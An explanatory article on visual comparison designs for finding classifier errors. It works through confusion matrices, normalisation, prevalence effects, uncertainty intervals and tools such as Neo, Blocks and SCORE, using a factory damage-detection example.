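# Visual comparison designs for finding and explaining classifier errors

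## What is compared when a classifier's errors are examined

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or damaged or sound for a photograph of a machine part. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and nearly all make mistakes. Developers look for those mistakes by running the classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled cases that were not used in training. They may then compare the classifier's answers with the correct ones, one classifier with another, the failures with the successes, or a single input with an altered copy of itself. Researchers in visualisation and machine learning have designed displays for all of these comparisons, and the designs differ in what they reveal and how much access to the classifier they require.

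### Model A and its 110 errors

Suppose a factory photographs its parts, and a classifier, Model A, flags the photographs that seem to show damage. The test set holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of damaged parts and 900 of sound ones. An inspector has examined every part by hand, and the inspector's verdict is the photograph's actual class. Model A's label is the predicted class. "Damaged" is the positive class, meaning the one the classifier is meant to detect.

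Each photograph then has one of four outcomes:

| | Predicted damaged | Predicted sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually damaged | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Actually sound | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a miss: the part is damaged and Model A passes it. A false positive is a false alarm. A table like this one, which counts test cases by actual and predicted class, is a confusion matrix, and three common scores come straight out of it:

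- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly: (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 0.89.
- Recall is the share of actual positives that the model flags: 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive: 80 / (80 + 90) = 0.47.

On the same test, Model A classifies 89% of the photographs correctly and detects four in five damaged parts, but more than half of the parts it flags as damaged are undamaged.

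Accuracy alone cannot separate these facts, because it depends only on the total number of errors, here 110. A model that missed all 100 damaged parts and raised 10 false alarms would also have an accuracy of 0.89, as would one that caught every damaged part and raised 110 false alarms. The factory would ship every damaged part if it used the first model, but would only make some needless inspections if it used the second.

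A model that never flags anything classifies all 900 sound parts correctly and misses all 100 damaged ones, which gives it an accuracy of 0.90, slightly higher than Model A's. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), the Indian edition of an international technical specification, recommends using trivial baselines like this one to interpret scores. It also advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced, which these are not. (ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* is a draft successor to the international text.) Prevalence, the share of cases that belong to a class, affects other scores too, as the next section explains.

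In this table the rows are actual classes and the columns are predicted classes, but the specification puts them the other way round. The formulas are the same in both layouts, but a reader who works by position ("divide the top left cell by its row") can easily get the wrong score. For example, *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) uses rows for actual classes and gives the correct formula for precision, but its accompanying sentence divides by the sum of the first row. In Model A's table that calculation gives 0.80, which is the recall.

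### Three levels of detail

The accuracy of 0.89 and the four counts describe the same 1,000 predictions at different levels of detail. *ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three levels. At the global level, one score sums up the whole test set. The class level includes the confusion matrix and scores for a particular class, such as recall. At the instance level, the analyst looks at single cases. In the factory, one such case might be a photograph of a cracked bracket that Model A labelled as sound.

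The 1,000 individual results determine the four counts, and the four counts determine the accuracy, but the reverse is not true. The matrix shows that Model A missed 20 damaged parts, but not which 20. Another classifier with the same four counts might miss the same 20, in which case running both models would catch no additional damaged parts. Or it might miss 20 different ones, in which case inspecting every part that either model flags would catch all 100, though probably with more false alarms.

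*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same loss with three object detectors, models that find and label things in a picture. All three have an average precision (a standard overall score for detectors) of 0.5, but one consistently finds the fronts of cars, while the other two find the backs. For a traffic camera that faces oncoming cars, this difference matters much more than the shared score.

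Analysts don't always work with single cases, mostly because it takes too long. Panavas and colleagues point out that test sets often contain thousands of images, each with many detections, and conclude that practitioners need the overall scores as well as the individual predictions. Some tools therefore connect the two levels. In *Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020), each bar of a chart and each cell of a confusion matrix also works as a button. Clicking the false-negative cell selects the cases it counts, and every other chart on the screen marks where those cases fall. An analyst could click on Model A's 20 misses and see at once whether most of them came from one camera.

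A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a feature, such as photographs taken in dim light. Slices are a level of comparison between classes and instances. They are small enough to suggest what causes the errors while still containing enough cases to count them.

### What makes something a comparison

"Compare" is a vague instruction. In *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison* (2018), Michael Gleicher tries to make it precise by dividing a comparison into two elements. The first is a set of targets, which are the things to compare. The second is an action that someone wants to perform on the relationship between them, which in practice amounts to a question about that relationship.

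Analysts can ask different questions about the same targets. Given Model A's 20 misses and 90 false alarms, one analyst may want to know which group is larger, or by how much (4.5 times). Another may want to dissect the difference and find out whether the false alarms involve shadows that look like cracks. A third may want to put the 90 false alarms in context, as 10% of the sound parts. A fourth may know all this already and need a chart that explains it to the factory's manager. Gleicher complains that earlier accounts of comparison often stopped at identifying a relationship. A bar chart that shows which group is larger may not help an analyst find what the errors in a group have in common.

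Some targets may be invisible. Gleicher calls a target implicit when it exists only in the viewer's memory or expectations. A manager who sees only the figure 0.89 and feels reassured is still comparing it with something, perhaps the 0.50 that coin-tossing would achieve on average. Printing the baseline of 0.90 next to the figure makes the target visible and removes the reason for reassurance.

The designs described below differ first in what they compare. Confusion matrices compare predicted classes with actual ones, and trees and flow diagrams can show the same counts. An error tree, which is a decision tree fitted to predict where another model is wrong, compares parts of the data to find where errors are concentrated. Side-by-side views compare two models or two groups of cases. A contrastive display compares the class the model chose with another that someone might have expected. A counterfactual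 display compares an input with an altered copy for which the model gives a different prediction.

Comparisons get harder as the number of targets grows and as the targets and the relationships between them become more complicated. Gleicher groups the remedies into scanning the items one after another, selecting a subset, and summarising. In the factory example, leafing through the 110 misclassified photographs is scanning, picking out the dim ones is selecting, and the confusion matrix is a summary. Scanning works better if the most important cases come first, so that the analyst can stop early.

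### Side by side, overlaid, or drawn as a difference

Once the targets and the question are clear, the designer has to choose a layout. Gleicher describes three basic ones and illustrates them with readings over time from two sensors, X and Y.

Juxtaposition places the targets next to each other, for example with one line chart for sensor X and another for sensor Y. Each chart is easy to read, but to compare them the viewer must look back and forth and remember their shapes. This gets difficult with many charts, especially if they do not share a scale.

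Superposition puts the targets in the same space, such as two lines on one chart, so the viewer can see directly where the lines cross. This only works if the targets are similar enough to share a space, and the display becomes cluttered as more targets are added.

Explicit encoding draws the relationship itself, which for the sensors could be a single line showing X minus Y. This saves the viewer from subtracting, but the designer has to know in advance which relationship matters, and the original readings may be hidden. A difference of 1 looks the same whether the sensors read 2 and 1 or 6 and 5.

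Each of these layouts can show the error rates of Model A, which misclassifies 20% of the damaged parts and 10% of the sound ones. Two separate charts, one for each kind of part, would juxtapose the rates. Two markers on one shared scale would superpose them. A single bar labelled "10 percentage points" would encode the difference explicitly, but a reader who saw only that bar could not tell whether the error rates were 20% and 10% or 60% and 50%. Designers often combine layouts for this reason, for example by printing the difference beneath a pair of charts.

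Layout is somewhat related to level of detail. In their survey of tools for comparing models, Hinterreiter and colleagues found that most use superposition for single-number scores and juxtaposition for matrices, images and text. That seems sensible, since several lines can share a chart more easily than several photographs can be overlaid. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (2020), a review of 127 research papers, found that the terms for these layouts are used in inconsistent and confused ways, so it helps to check what each author means by them.

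### How much access a display needs

A display can show only the data its maker can obtain. Many tools in this field are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any classifier without looking inside it. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that this flexibility lets a team replace its model and keep the same explanations, or compare two models that work in entirely different ways. The paper also concedes that some domains may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that treating the model as a black box may then be unacceptable.

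But "without looking inside" leaves a lot open. The system from Gleicher and colleagues takes the test cases, their correct labels and the predictions, all of which could sit in a file long after the factory had deleted the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold*, also call their tool model-agnostic, and it draws on the model's probabilities and the features of the cases as well. Among the methods that Ribeiro and colleagues describe is changing an input and watching how the model reacts, for which the model has to be running. It is more useful to ask exactly what an analyst must have, in rising order of demand:

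| Access | What the analyst has in the factory example | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | The actual and predicted class of each photograph | Counting each kind of error |
| Scores | Model A's number for "damaged", such as 0.48 | Telling near misses from confident mistakes |
| Descriptive features | The lighting, camera and type of part for each photograph | Finding slices where errors are common |
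| Queries | A working copy of Model A that accepts new photographs | Altering a photograph and recording the new prediction |
| Internals | Model A's parameters and intermediate calculations | Tracing how the model arrived at a prediction |

The order is rough. A factory might have excellent records of its lighting but no scores, and a display that needs the lighting records can work without the scores.

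More access to a classifier's outputs does not necessarily give a better answer to the original question. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studied auditors who must decide, using as few queries as possible, whether a classifier treats two groups of people too differently. Seeing scores as well as decisions sometimes cut the number of queries substantially, but it helped little when the difference between the groups was close to the permitted limit. Scores also changed what the auditors were measuring, because a gap in average scores differs from a gap in decisions. Suppose Model A flags any photograph that scores 0.5 or more. Two photographs that score 0.4 each have the same average as a pair that scores 0.1 and 0.7, but only the second pair contains a flagged photograph.

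The step from features to queries is probably the biggest on the scale. With features, an analyst might discover that most of Model A's misses come from dimly lit photographs. This is a correlation, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a feature that distinguishes the failures may not have caused them. For example, the camera that takes the dim photographs might be the one pointed at the part with the finest cracks. With queries, the analyst can brighten one of the missed photographs without changing anything else and see whether Model A now flags it.

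The coarser terms "black box", "grey box" and "white box" are often used too, but they do not match these steps exactly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers outside testing of the most advanced AI systems rather than classifiers. It defines black-box access as sending queries and seeing outputs, grey-box access as also having a limited view of the internals, and white-box access as full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that some people use "white-box" for seeing only a classifier's logits, the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities, and not its parameters. Gleicher and colleagues use "black box" for a method that works from stored results and does not need to query the model.

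## What a confusion matrix shows and what it hides

A confusion matrix can be built for any number of classes from just the actual and predicted class of each test case. With C classes it has C rows and C columns, and the entry n_ij is the number of test cases of class i that the classifier labelled as class j (Beddar-Wiesing and colleagues give the same definition). Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, where i = j, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. If damaged is class 1 and sound is class 2, Model A has n_11 = 80, n_12 = 20, n_21 = 90 and n_22 = 810.

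### Three ways to turn counts into shares

Software often displays shares instead of counts, a step known as normalisation, and it can divide by three different totals. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices*, match each version to a probability, and each probability answers a different question about the factory:

- Dividing by the row total gives the probability of a predicted class when the actual class is known. What share of damaged parts does Model A miss? 20 / 100 = 0.20.
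- Dividing by the column total gives the probability of an actual class when the prediction is known. If Model A flags a part, how likely is it to be damaged? 80 / 170 = 0.47.
- Dividing by the grand total gives the probability of the combination. What share of all photographs show a damaged part that Model A passes? 20 / 1,000 = 0.02.

| Cell | Count | By row | By column | By total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
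| True positives | 80 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| False negatives | 20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| False positives | 90 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| True negatives | 810 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Most software also colours the cells, and the colours can mislead in different ways depending on which total the counts are divided by. Suppose that zero is white and the largest value is black. After division by the grand total, the cell for the 810 true negatives is black and the other three are pale, so a reader might barely notice the errors. After division by row, the misses look twice as dark as the false alarms, although there are 4.5 times as many false alarms. After division by column, the false alarms are darker than the true positives and the misses almost vanish, although Model A misses a fifth of all damaged parts. A reader who doesn't know which total the software used can't tell which impression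 to trust.

One remedy is to leave the diagonal out of the colour scale, so that the errors get the full colour range. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) does this by default, because correct predictions usually make up most of the total. It also keeps empty cells white and uses a light-to-dark scale instead of a rainbow palette. *Neo* (2021), an interactive matrix viewer, offers leaving out the diagonal as an option. But the darkest cell then marks the most common error, even if that error is rare. A model with two errors could look as bad as one with two hundred, unless both matrices share a scale or print their numbers.

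In a matrix with more than two classes, a very common class, or one that the model predicts too often, leaves a dark stripe that can hide which classes the model treats as similar. Erbani and colleagues propose rescaling rows and columns in turn until every row and every column adds up to 1. To test this, they trained one copy of a network on balanced data and another on unbalanced data, then checked which normalisation brought the second network's matrix closest to the first's. Their method consistently came closest on four image collections, though every method got worse as the imbalance grew.

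Making the rows and columns all add up to 1 would not help the factory, however, because it forces the two error cells in a two-class matrix to be equal. Model A's would both become 0.14, which would remove the difference between its misses and false alarms.

### The same classifier at a different prevalence

Suppose the factory tests Model A again, this time on 500 damaged and 500 sound parts. The model still catches 80% of the damaged parts and still raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones:

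| | Predicted damaged | Predicted sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually damaged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Actually sound | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Precision is now 400 / 450 = 0.89, up from 0.47, while accuracy has dropped from 0.89 to 0.85. The classifier and the row-normalised matrix are the same as before. Only the prevalence of damage has changed, from 10% to 50%.

If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate (the share of sound parts that the model flags), then

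precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, start with the same four counts as Model A and apply this formula at prevalences down to 1 in 1,000, where precision is 0.008. At that prevalence, such a model checking 10,000 parts would flag 8 of the 10 damaged ones and 999 sound ones. Of the 22 scores they derive from the matrix, 11 change with prevalence.

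Developers often collect extra examples of a rare class to get a usable test set. The recall from such a test may carry over to the production line, but the precision won't, and the factory should recalculate it for the prevalence it expects. That calculation assumes that r and f stay the same, but Baygin and colleagues warn that they rarely do in real data, since the mix of cases tends to change along with prevalence. A bad batch of metal might produce more damaged parts and also bigger cracks, which are easier to see.

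### Separating prevalence from discrimination

Precision therefore mixes two things: how common damage is, and how well the classifier tells damaged parts from sound ones. Lovell, McCarron and colleagues (2021), in *Taking the Confusion Out of Multinomial Confusion Matrices and Imbalanced Classes*, pull them apart with a method called confusR. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In odds, Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication:

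odds of damage after a flag = odds of damage beforehand × (r / f)

The ratio r / f is the positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive. For Model A it is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. In the first test, a flag raises the odds from 100 to 900, or 1/9, to 8/9, which is a probability of 8/17, or 0.47. In the balanced test, it raises the odds from 1 to 8, a probability of 0.89. The factor is 8 in both tests, so the difference in probability comes entirely from prevalence.

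Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, which is easy to draw. The confusR display gives each class one line on a logarithmic scale, with one mark for the odds beforehand and another for the odds afterwards. The distance between the marks is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and a second panel shows that ratio on its own. For Model A, the distance would be the same in both tests, and only the starting point would change.

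With more than two classes, the method compares each class with all the others combined. One example is a classifier that predicts where in the body a cancer began, tested on 1,408 cases. Its predictions of lung are right 80% of the time (180 of 225), and its predictions of cervix 57% of the time (4 of 7). But lung cancers are about 21 times as common as cervical cancers in the data. The likelihood ratios, which account for this difference, are about 20 for lung and 169 for cervix, calculated from the published counts. A prediction of cervix is therefore much stronger evidence for cervical cancer than a prediction of lung is for lung cancer.

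But the likelihood ratio alone isn't enough to measure a model's ability. A model with a recall of 0.08 and a false positive rate of 0.01 also scores 8, and it misses 92% of the damaged parts. In the cancer data, the adrenal class has an infinite ratio because no other cancer was mistaken for it, yet the classifier found only 7 of the 12 adrenal cases. Having no false positives is common when classes are small: in a test on 369 handwritten symbols, 34 classes had an infinite ratio, and 3 had no defined ratio because the classifier never predicted them. The display also doesn't show which classes the model confuses with which, and Lovell and colleagues recommend it as a complement to the matrix.

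### How far to trust a count

The cervix figures are based on 11 actual cases and 3 false positives, so a few different patients could have changed them a lot. Model A's counts are less sensitive to a few cases, but they also come from a sample. If the factory photographed another 100 damaged parts, Model A probably wouldn't miss exactly 20 again.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share p observed in n independent cases, its two ends are

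[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.20 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 13% to 29%. Model A's false positive rate, which comes from 900 sound parts, has a much narrower interval of about 8% to 12%. And if the test set had held only 10 damaged parts, of which Model A missed 2, the observed rate would still be 20% but the interval would stretch from 6% to 51%. A row-normalised matrix would print the same 0.20 in both cases.

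Many researchers use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) shows that it can perform badly when samples are small or scores are close to 1. For a recall of 0.88 on 30 positive cases, the Wald interval is 0.76 to 1.00, while the Wilson interval is 0.72 to 0.96. If a model missed none of 30 damaged parts, the Wald interval would have zero width, implying that the model is certain to catch every damaged part. The Wilson interval would allow a miss rate of up to 11%.

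Both formulas assume independent cases. If the factory's 100 photographs showed 25 damaged parts from four angles each, the misses would tend to come in groups and the true uncertainty would be larger. In one constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, 700 recordings come from 10 people. Treating the recordings as independent gives an accuracy interval of 0.83 to 0.88, but accounting for the grouping by person widens it to 0.68 to 0.92.

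An interval describes only one rate at a time. In *Never mind the metrics—what about the uncertainty?*, Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) draw the uncertainty of the whole two-class matrix. They start by treating every possible recall and false positive rate as equally likely, update both with the observed counts, and calculate the probability of each matrix that a further test might produce. They plot each possible matrix as a circle on a grid, with false positive rate along one axis and recall along the other, and make the circle's area proportional to the matrix's probability. To get the distribution of a score, they add up the probabilities of all the matrices that give the same value.

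By this calculation, Model A would probably catch between the high 60s and about 90 of the next 100 damaged parts. This range is wider than the Wilson interval because it includes chance variation in both the first test and the second. The example in the 2022 work has only 20 positive and 40 negative cases, and the range of plausible values for every score is so wide that it could easily exceed the difference between two competing classifiers. Choosing a different score therefore does not help. The range shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as much data. For a rare class, the number that matters is the number of cases in that class.

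### Putting the scores back

More data would make the counts more precise, but the matrix would still leave out some information, starting with the classifier's score. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, point out that an ordinary matrix doesn't distinguish a prediction made with 51% probability from one made with 99%. Their alternative divides each case among the cells of its row. If Model A gave a damaged part a score of 0.48, it would add 0.48 to the true positives and 0.52 to the false negatives. This recovers some of the detail, but the cells still hold totals. An average of 0.80 for the damaged parts could mean that every one scored 0.80, or that 80 scored 1 and 20 scored 0.

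The matrix also depends on a threshold that it doesn't display. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.28 raises recall from 0.82 to 0.95 and cuts precision from 0.60 to 0.35, with the same model and scores. Each threshold has its own matrix, and a reader who sees only one may not realise there are others.

*Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)* (Hasler and Fischer, 2024) shows how the matrix changes when a classifier may reject uncertain cases. The classifier rejects every case whose certainty, measured for example by the probability of the predicted class, falls below a chosen threshold. The plot's horizontal axis is the share of cases accepted. Above each point is a stack of coloured bands, one for each cell of the matrix, and the height of each band is the number of accepted cases in that cell. Where the classifier accepts every case, the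 bands show the same counts as the ordinary matrix. As the threshold rises, the bands get thinner, and the reader can see which kinds of case are rejected first.

In their worked example, Hasler and Fischer ask the reader to imagine two artificial classes as 80 ill and 160 healthy people. A conventional curve of accuracy against acceptance rate stays fairly flat and then climbs steeply once the classifier accepts fewer than 30% of cases. The stacked plot shows the reason for the climb, which the curve does not. In that range, the band of healthy people labelled ill shrinks quickly, while the band of correctly detected ill people hardly changes. A variant of the plot puts errors below a horizontal line and correct predictions above it, which makes both easier to compare.

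A factory could use such a plot to decide how many photographs to pass to a human inspector, and to check whether these would include most of Model A's misses. It would not help in choosing the threshold for flagging, because rejecting a doubtful case removes it from the stack without moving it from one predicted class to the other. Hasler and Fischer demonstrate the plot only on artificial data and did not test it with readers, so their claim that it is more intuitive than the usual curves remains untested. (Squares, a display covered in the next section, shows scores for individual cases.)

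### What the errors have in common and what they cost

Because the matrix doesn't record which 20 damaged parts Model A missed, it can't show what they have in common or why the model missed them. It also leaves out what each error costs. Baygin and colleagues assume that a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Under that assumption, lowering the threshold to 0.28 cuts the total cost by about a third, even though the number of errors more than doubles. Real costs are harder to determine. Lovell and colleagues note that a doctor and a patient may disagree widely about how serious the same mistake is, and suggest that anyone reporting a score that weighs both kinds of error equally should at least say so.

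Errors in the same cell can also differ in seriousness. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) weights each error by how much the labellers agreed on the case. A model that errs on clear cases then scores worse than one with the same accuracy that errs on disputed cases. That seems reasonable when disagreement means that either answer is acceptable. It would be a poor rule for a faint crack in a brake part, because the crack could kill someone even though inspectors might well disagree about it.

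### When the reference label is in doubt

Such disagreement raises a more basic problem, because every cell of the matrix depends on the actual class being labeled correctly. Suppose the inspector had overlooked damage in 10 of the parts that Model A flagged. Correcting those labels would turn 10 false positives into true positives and raise Model A's precision from 0.47 to 0.53 without any change to its predictions.

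Sometimes there is no single correct label. If three of five inspectors call a scratch damage and two don't, a majority vote records the part as damaged, just as it would if all five had agreed. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines how such votes affect calibration, the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. One experiment used an artificial data set with a group of ambiguous cases, for which 70% of labels would name one class and 30% another. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, cut the calibration error from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against the real spread of labels. The correction had made the model more confident about cases on which people disagree, and a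 test that used only the majority labels would have counted this as an improvement.

A confusion matrix built from majority labels discards the inspectors' individual votes, the same information that is lost when calibration is measured against those labels. If the factory kept the votes, it could make one matrix for the parts on which all its inspectors agreed and another for the rest.

Anglin suggests a disagreement matrix for cases where nobody can say whether the person or the machine is right. It has the same four counts, but neither set of labels is treated as the truth, so the off-diagonal cells count disagreements rather than errors. Positive agreement replaces recall. It is twice the number of cases that both call positive, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the disagreements. For Model A and the inspector this is 160 / (160 + 20 + 90) = 0.59, and swapping the model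 and the inspector would not change it. Positive agreement doesn't show who was right about the 110 disputed parts. The factory could settle that only with better evidence, perhaps by cutting some of the parts open.

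## Confusion matrices with many, nested or multiple labels

A classifier with K classes can make K(K − 1) kinds of error, because it can mistake each class for any of the K − 1 others. Two classes allow 2 kinds of error and ten classes allow 90. The best-known benchmark from ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes and so allows 999,000. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs, so even a model that misclassified them all would leave at least 949,000 error cells of the confusion matrix empty.

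Besides large numbers of labels, a confusion matrix may have to show nested labels, as when "hairline crack" is a kind of "crack", or several labels for one photograph. Before designing *Neo*, Görtler, Hohman and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners at Apple about how they use confusion matrices. Fourteen mainly used them to evaluate models, and seven looked for patterns in the errors that might help them fix a model. Nine worked with nested labels, typically two to four levels deep, and 11 worked with data in which each case has several labels. Eleven wanted scores such as precision and recall next to the matrix, to avoid repeatedly calculating them from the cells. The survey covered only people at one company who already used confusion matrices regularly, so it is better evidence of what experienced users lack than of how common these needs are elsewhere.

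### Reordering the classes

The classes in a matrix can go in any order, as long as the rows and columns use the same one, which keeps correct predictions on the diagonal. Suppose the factory adds a second classifier that names the type of damage, and tests it on 100 photographs of each of four types. In alphabetical order, with actual classes in the rows, the matrix is:

| | Crack | Rust | Scratch | Stain |
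|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 92 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Rust | 0 | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Scratch | 4 | 1 | 95 | 0 |
| Stain | 0 | 3 | 0 | 97 |

Moving scratch next to crack gives:

| | Crack | Scratch | Rust | Stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 92 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Scratch | 4 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Rust | 0 | 0 | 94 | 6 |
| Stain | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97 |

All but one of the 22 errors now fall into two blocks along the diagonal. A careful reader could have found this pattern in the first table, but would have little chance of doing so with 400 classes.

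To reorder a large matrix automatically, an algorithm needs a measure of how good an order is. Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, multiplies each count by its distance from the diagonal and adds up the results:

f = Σ n_ij × |i − j|

A lower total is better. The alphabetical order above scores 43 and the second order scores 22. Finding the best possible order is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly for every large matrix. Thoma therefore uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse order in the hope of finding a better one later. Each step either swaps two classes or moves a whole run of neighbouring classes. Moving a run helps when, for example, cars and buses separate two groups of dog breeds, because moving any single class would make the total worse but moving a whole group would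 improve it.

Reordering the classes can greatly reduce how much of a large confusion matrix people need to read. Thoma's classifier for 369 handwritten symbols has a matrix too big to read at once, and splitting it into pieces of at most 50 by 50 cells gives 64 pieces. After reordering, people need to read only the 8 pieces along the diagonal, because the others are almost empty.

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* applies the same idea to ImageNet with a tool called Blocks. Two large blocks in the confusion matrix, one for natural objects and one for artefacts, contain more than 98% of the errors. If the errors were scattered at random, two blocks of equal size would contain about half of them. Each block contains smaller ones for groups such as birds or dogs.

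The errors outside the blocks are fewer but often more interesting, since they are between classes that ought to look different. In ImageNet, many of the frequent ones come from the choice of classes. The benchmark has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses, dark glasses", which even a better model could not reliably separate because they mean the same thing. It also separates mushrooms from boletes, which are mushrooms, and airplanes from wings. Such problems affect about 5% of the classes.

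### Collapsing and filtering

When the classes have a hierarchy, the software can merge a whole branch into one row and one column. The factory might group cracks and scratches as "broken surface", and rust and stains as "discoloured surface". To collapse the matrix, the software adds up the cells in each block:

| | Broken surface | Discoloured surface |
|---|---|---|
| Broken surface | 199 | 1 |
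| Discoloured surface | 0 | 200 |

The classifier hasn't changed, but 22 errors have become 1. A prediction now counts as correct if it falls anywhere in the right group, so the 8 cracks labelled as scratches are no longer errors. This is misleading if the factory repairs scratched parts and scraps cracked ones. (Görtler and colleagues justify adding the cells by calling them independent, but the sum is valid because they are mutually exclusive: each photograph belongs to exactly one cell.)

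*Neo* starts with a large hierarchy fully collapsed and lets the user open one branch at a time, recalculating the scores at each step. In one scenario, Görtler and colleagues use it to explore the errors of an ImageNet classifier. Within the branch for geological forms, most classes have an accuracy of 91% to 99%, but the "shore" group has only 88%. Opening it shows some expected confusion between lakesides and seasides, and more between these two and sandbars and promontories, which belong to another group. An analyst who opened only the shore group would have missed the second set of errors.

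Blocks shows the class hierarchy beside the matrix as an icicle plot, a set of nested rectangles that each stand for a group of classes. A rectangle's colour can show the group's recall or precision. Clicking a rectangle marks the group's false negatives with a horizontal band across the matrix and its false positives with a vertical one.

Filtering hides errors instead of merging them. Blocks can hide cells below a chosen count, or cases where the correct class was among the model's top few guesses. It can also select cases by the model's probabilities. Selecting errors where the model was very confident and gave the labelled class almost no chance exposed mislabelled photographs, including a lion labelled as a monkey. But a count filter can hide rare confusions, however serious they are. With 50 validation photographs per class, a minimum count of 10 hides any confusion that affects less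 than a fifth of a class.

A cell that is one pixel wide may be hard to see even if it isn't filtered out. The Blocks tool can surround each filled cell with a pale halo, which makes isolated errors visible but also shades empty cells. One outside expert praised the tool, and its designers acknowledge that it still needs a usability study.

### Several labels for one case

Suppose Model A also predicts what kind of part is in each photograph, either a bracket or a gear. Each photograph then has two actual labels and two predicted ones, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations. This table has a row for each actual pair and a column for each predicted pair:

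| | Bracket, damaged | Bracket, sound | Gear, damaged | Gear, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket, damaged | 55 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bracket, sound | 25 | 415 | 0 | 10 |
| Gear, damaged | 1 | 7 | 23 | 9 |
| Gear, sound | 5 | 5 | 60 | 380 |

*Neo* treats such a table as a probability distribution. Dividing every count by 1,000 gives the probability of each combination, and the user can then apply three standard operations.

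Marginalising removes a label by adding up the counts across all its values. Ignoring the type of part gives 55 + 1 + 1 + 23 = 80 damaged parts that Model A flags, and the other sums are 20, 90 and 810, as before. Ignoring damage instead gives a matrix of brackets against gears, with 30 errors.

Conditioning keeps only the cases with a particular value of one label and divides the counts by their total. Among the 490 actual gears, 40 are damaged and Model A misses 16 of them, a recall of 0.60. It misses only 4 of the 60 damaged brackets, a recall of 0.93. The overall recall of 0.80 does not show this difference.

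Nesting puts one label inside another, which produces the full table above. This table can show whether two kinds of error occur together. Model A misses the damage on 7 of the 8 damaged gears that it mistakes for brackets, but on only 9 of the 32 that it recognises as gears. Neither of the smaller matrices contains this information. Eight cases are too few to establish that the errors are linked, but the factory could check whether Model A searches the wrong places for damage once it has misidentified the part.

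Each operation produces another probability distribution, so the user can chain operations. For example, the user can condition on gears and then marginalise without special code. *Neo* also saves the chosen operations as a short text specification, so a colleague can reopen the same view.

However, nested tables grow quickly as labels are added. Görtler and colleagues give the example of a fruit label and a taste label with three values each, which produce a matrix of 81 cells. Six yes-or-no labels produce 4,096. In their example of a classifier with six such labels for abusive online comments, they look at only one or two labels at a time. The matrix for mild toxicity alone shows that a simple model found only about 2,000 of roughly 5,000 toxic comments. Görtler and colleagues describe three scenarios that show what an analyst could do with *Neo*, but they did not measure whether it helps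 people analyse models better.

The two labels in the factory example each have exactly one value. Some classifiers instead assign any number of tags, and then a confusion matrix between tags may not exist. Suppose a part has a crack and rust, and a model predicts a crack and a stain. *MLMC* (2025), a tool for evaluating such classifiers without confusion matrices, scores each tag separately: crack is a true positive, rust a false negative and stain a false positive. The model might have confused rust with a stain, or it might have missed the rust and detected a stain somewhere else, and the labels don't show which happened. *Neo* treats each tag as its own yes-or-no label, which avoids the problem but doesn't show which tags the model mistakes for each other.

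### Scores in place of cells

All of these matrices leave out the classifier's scores. *Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues, 2016) replaces the matrix with a display that includes them. Each class has a column, and each box in the column represents a test case. A box's height in the column shows the case's score for that class, and its fill shows whether the prediction was correct, a false positive or a false negative. Users can go from a box to the case itself.

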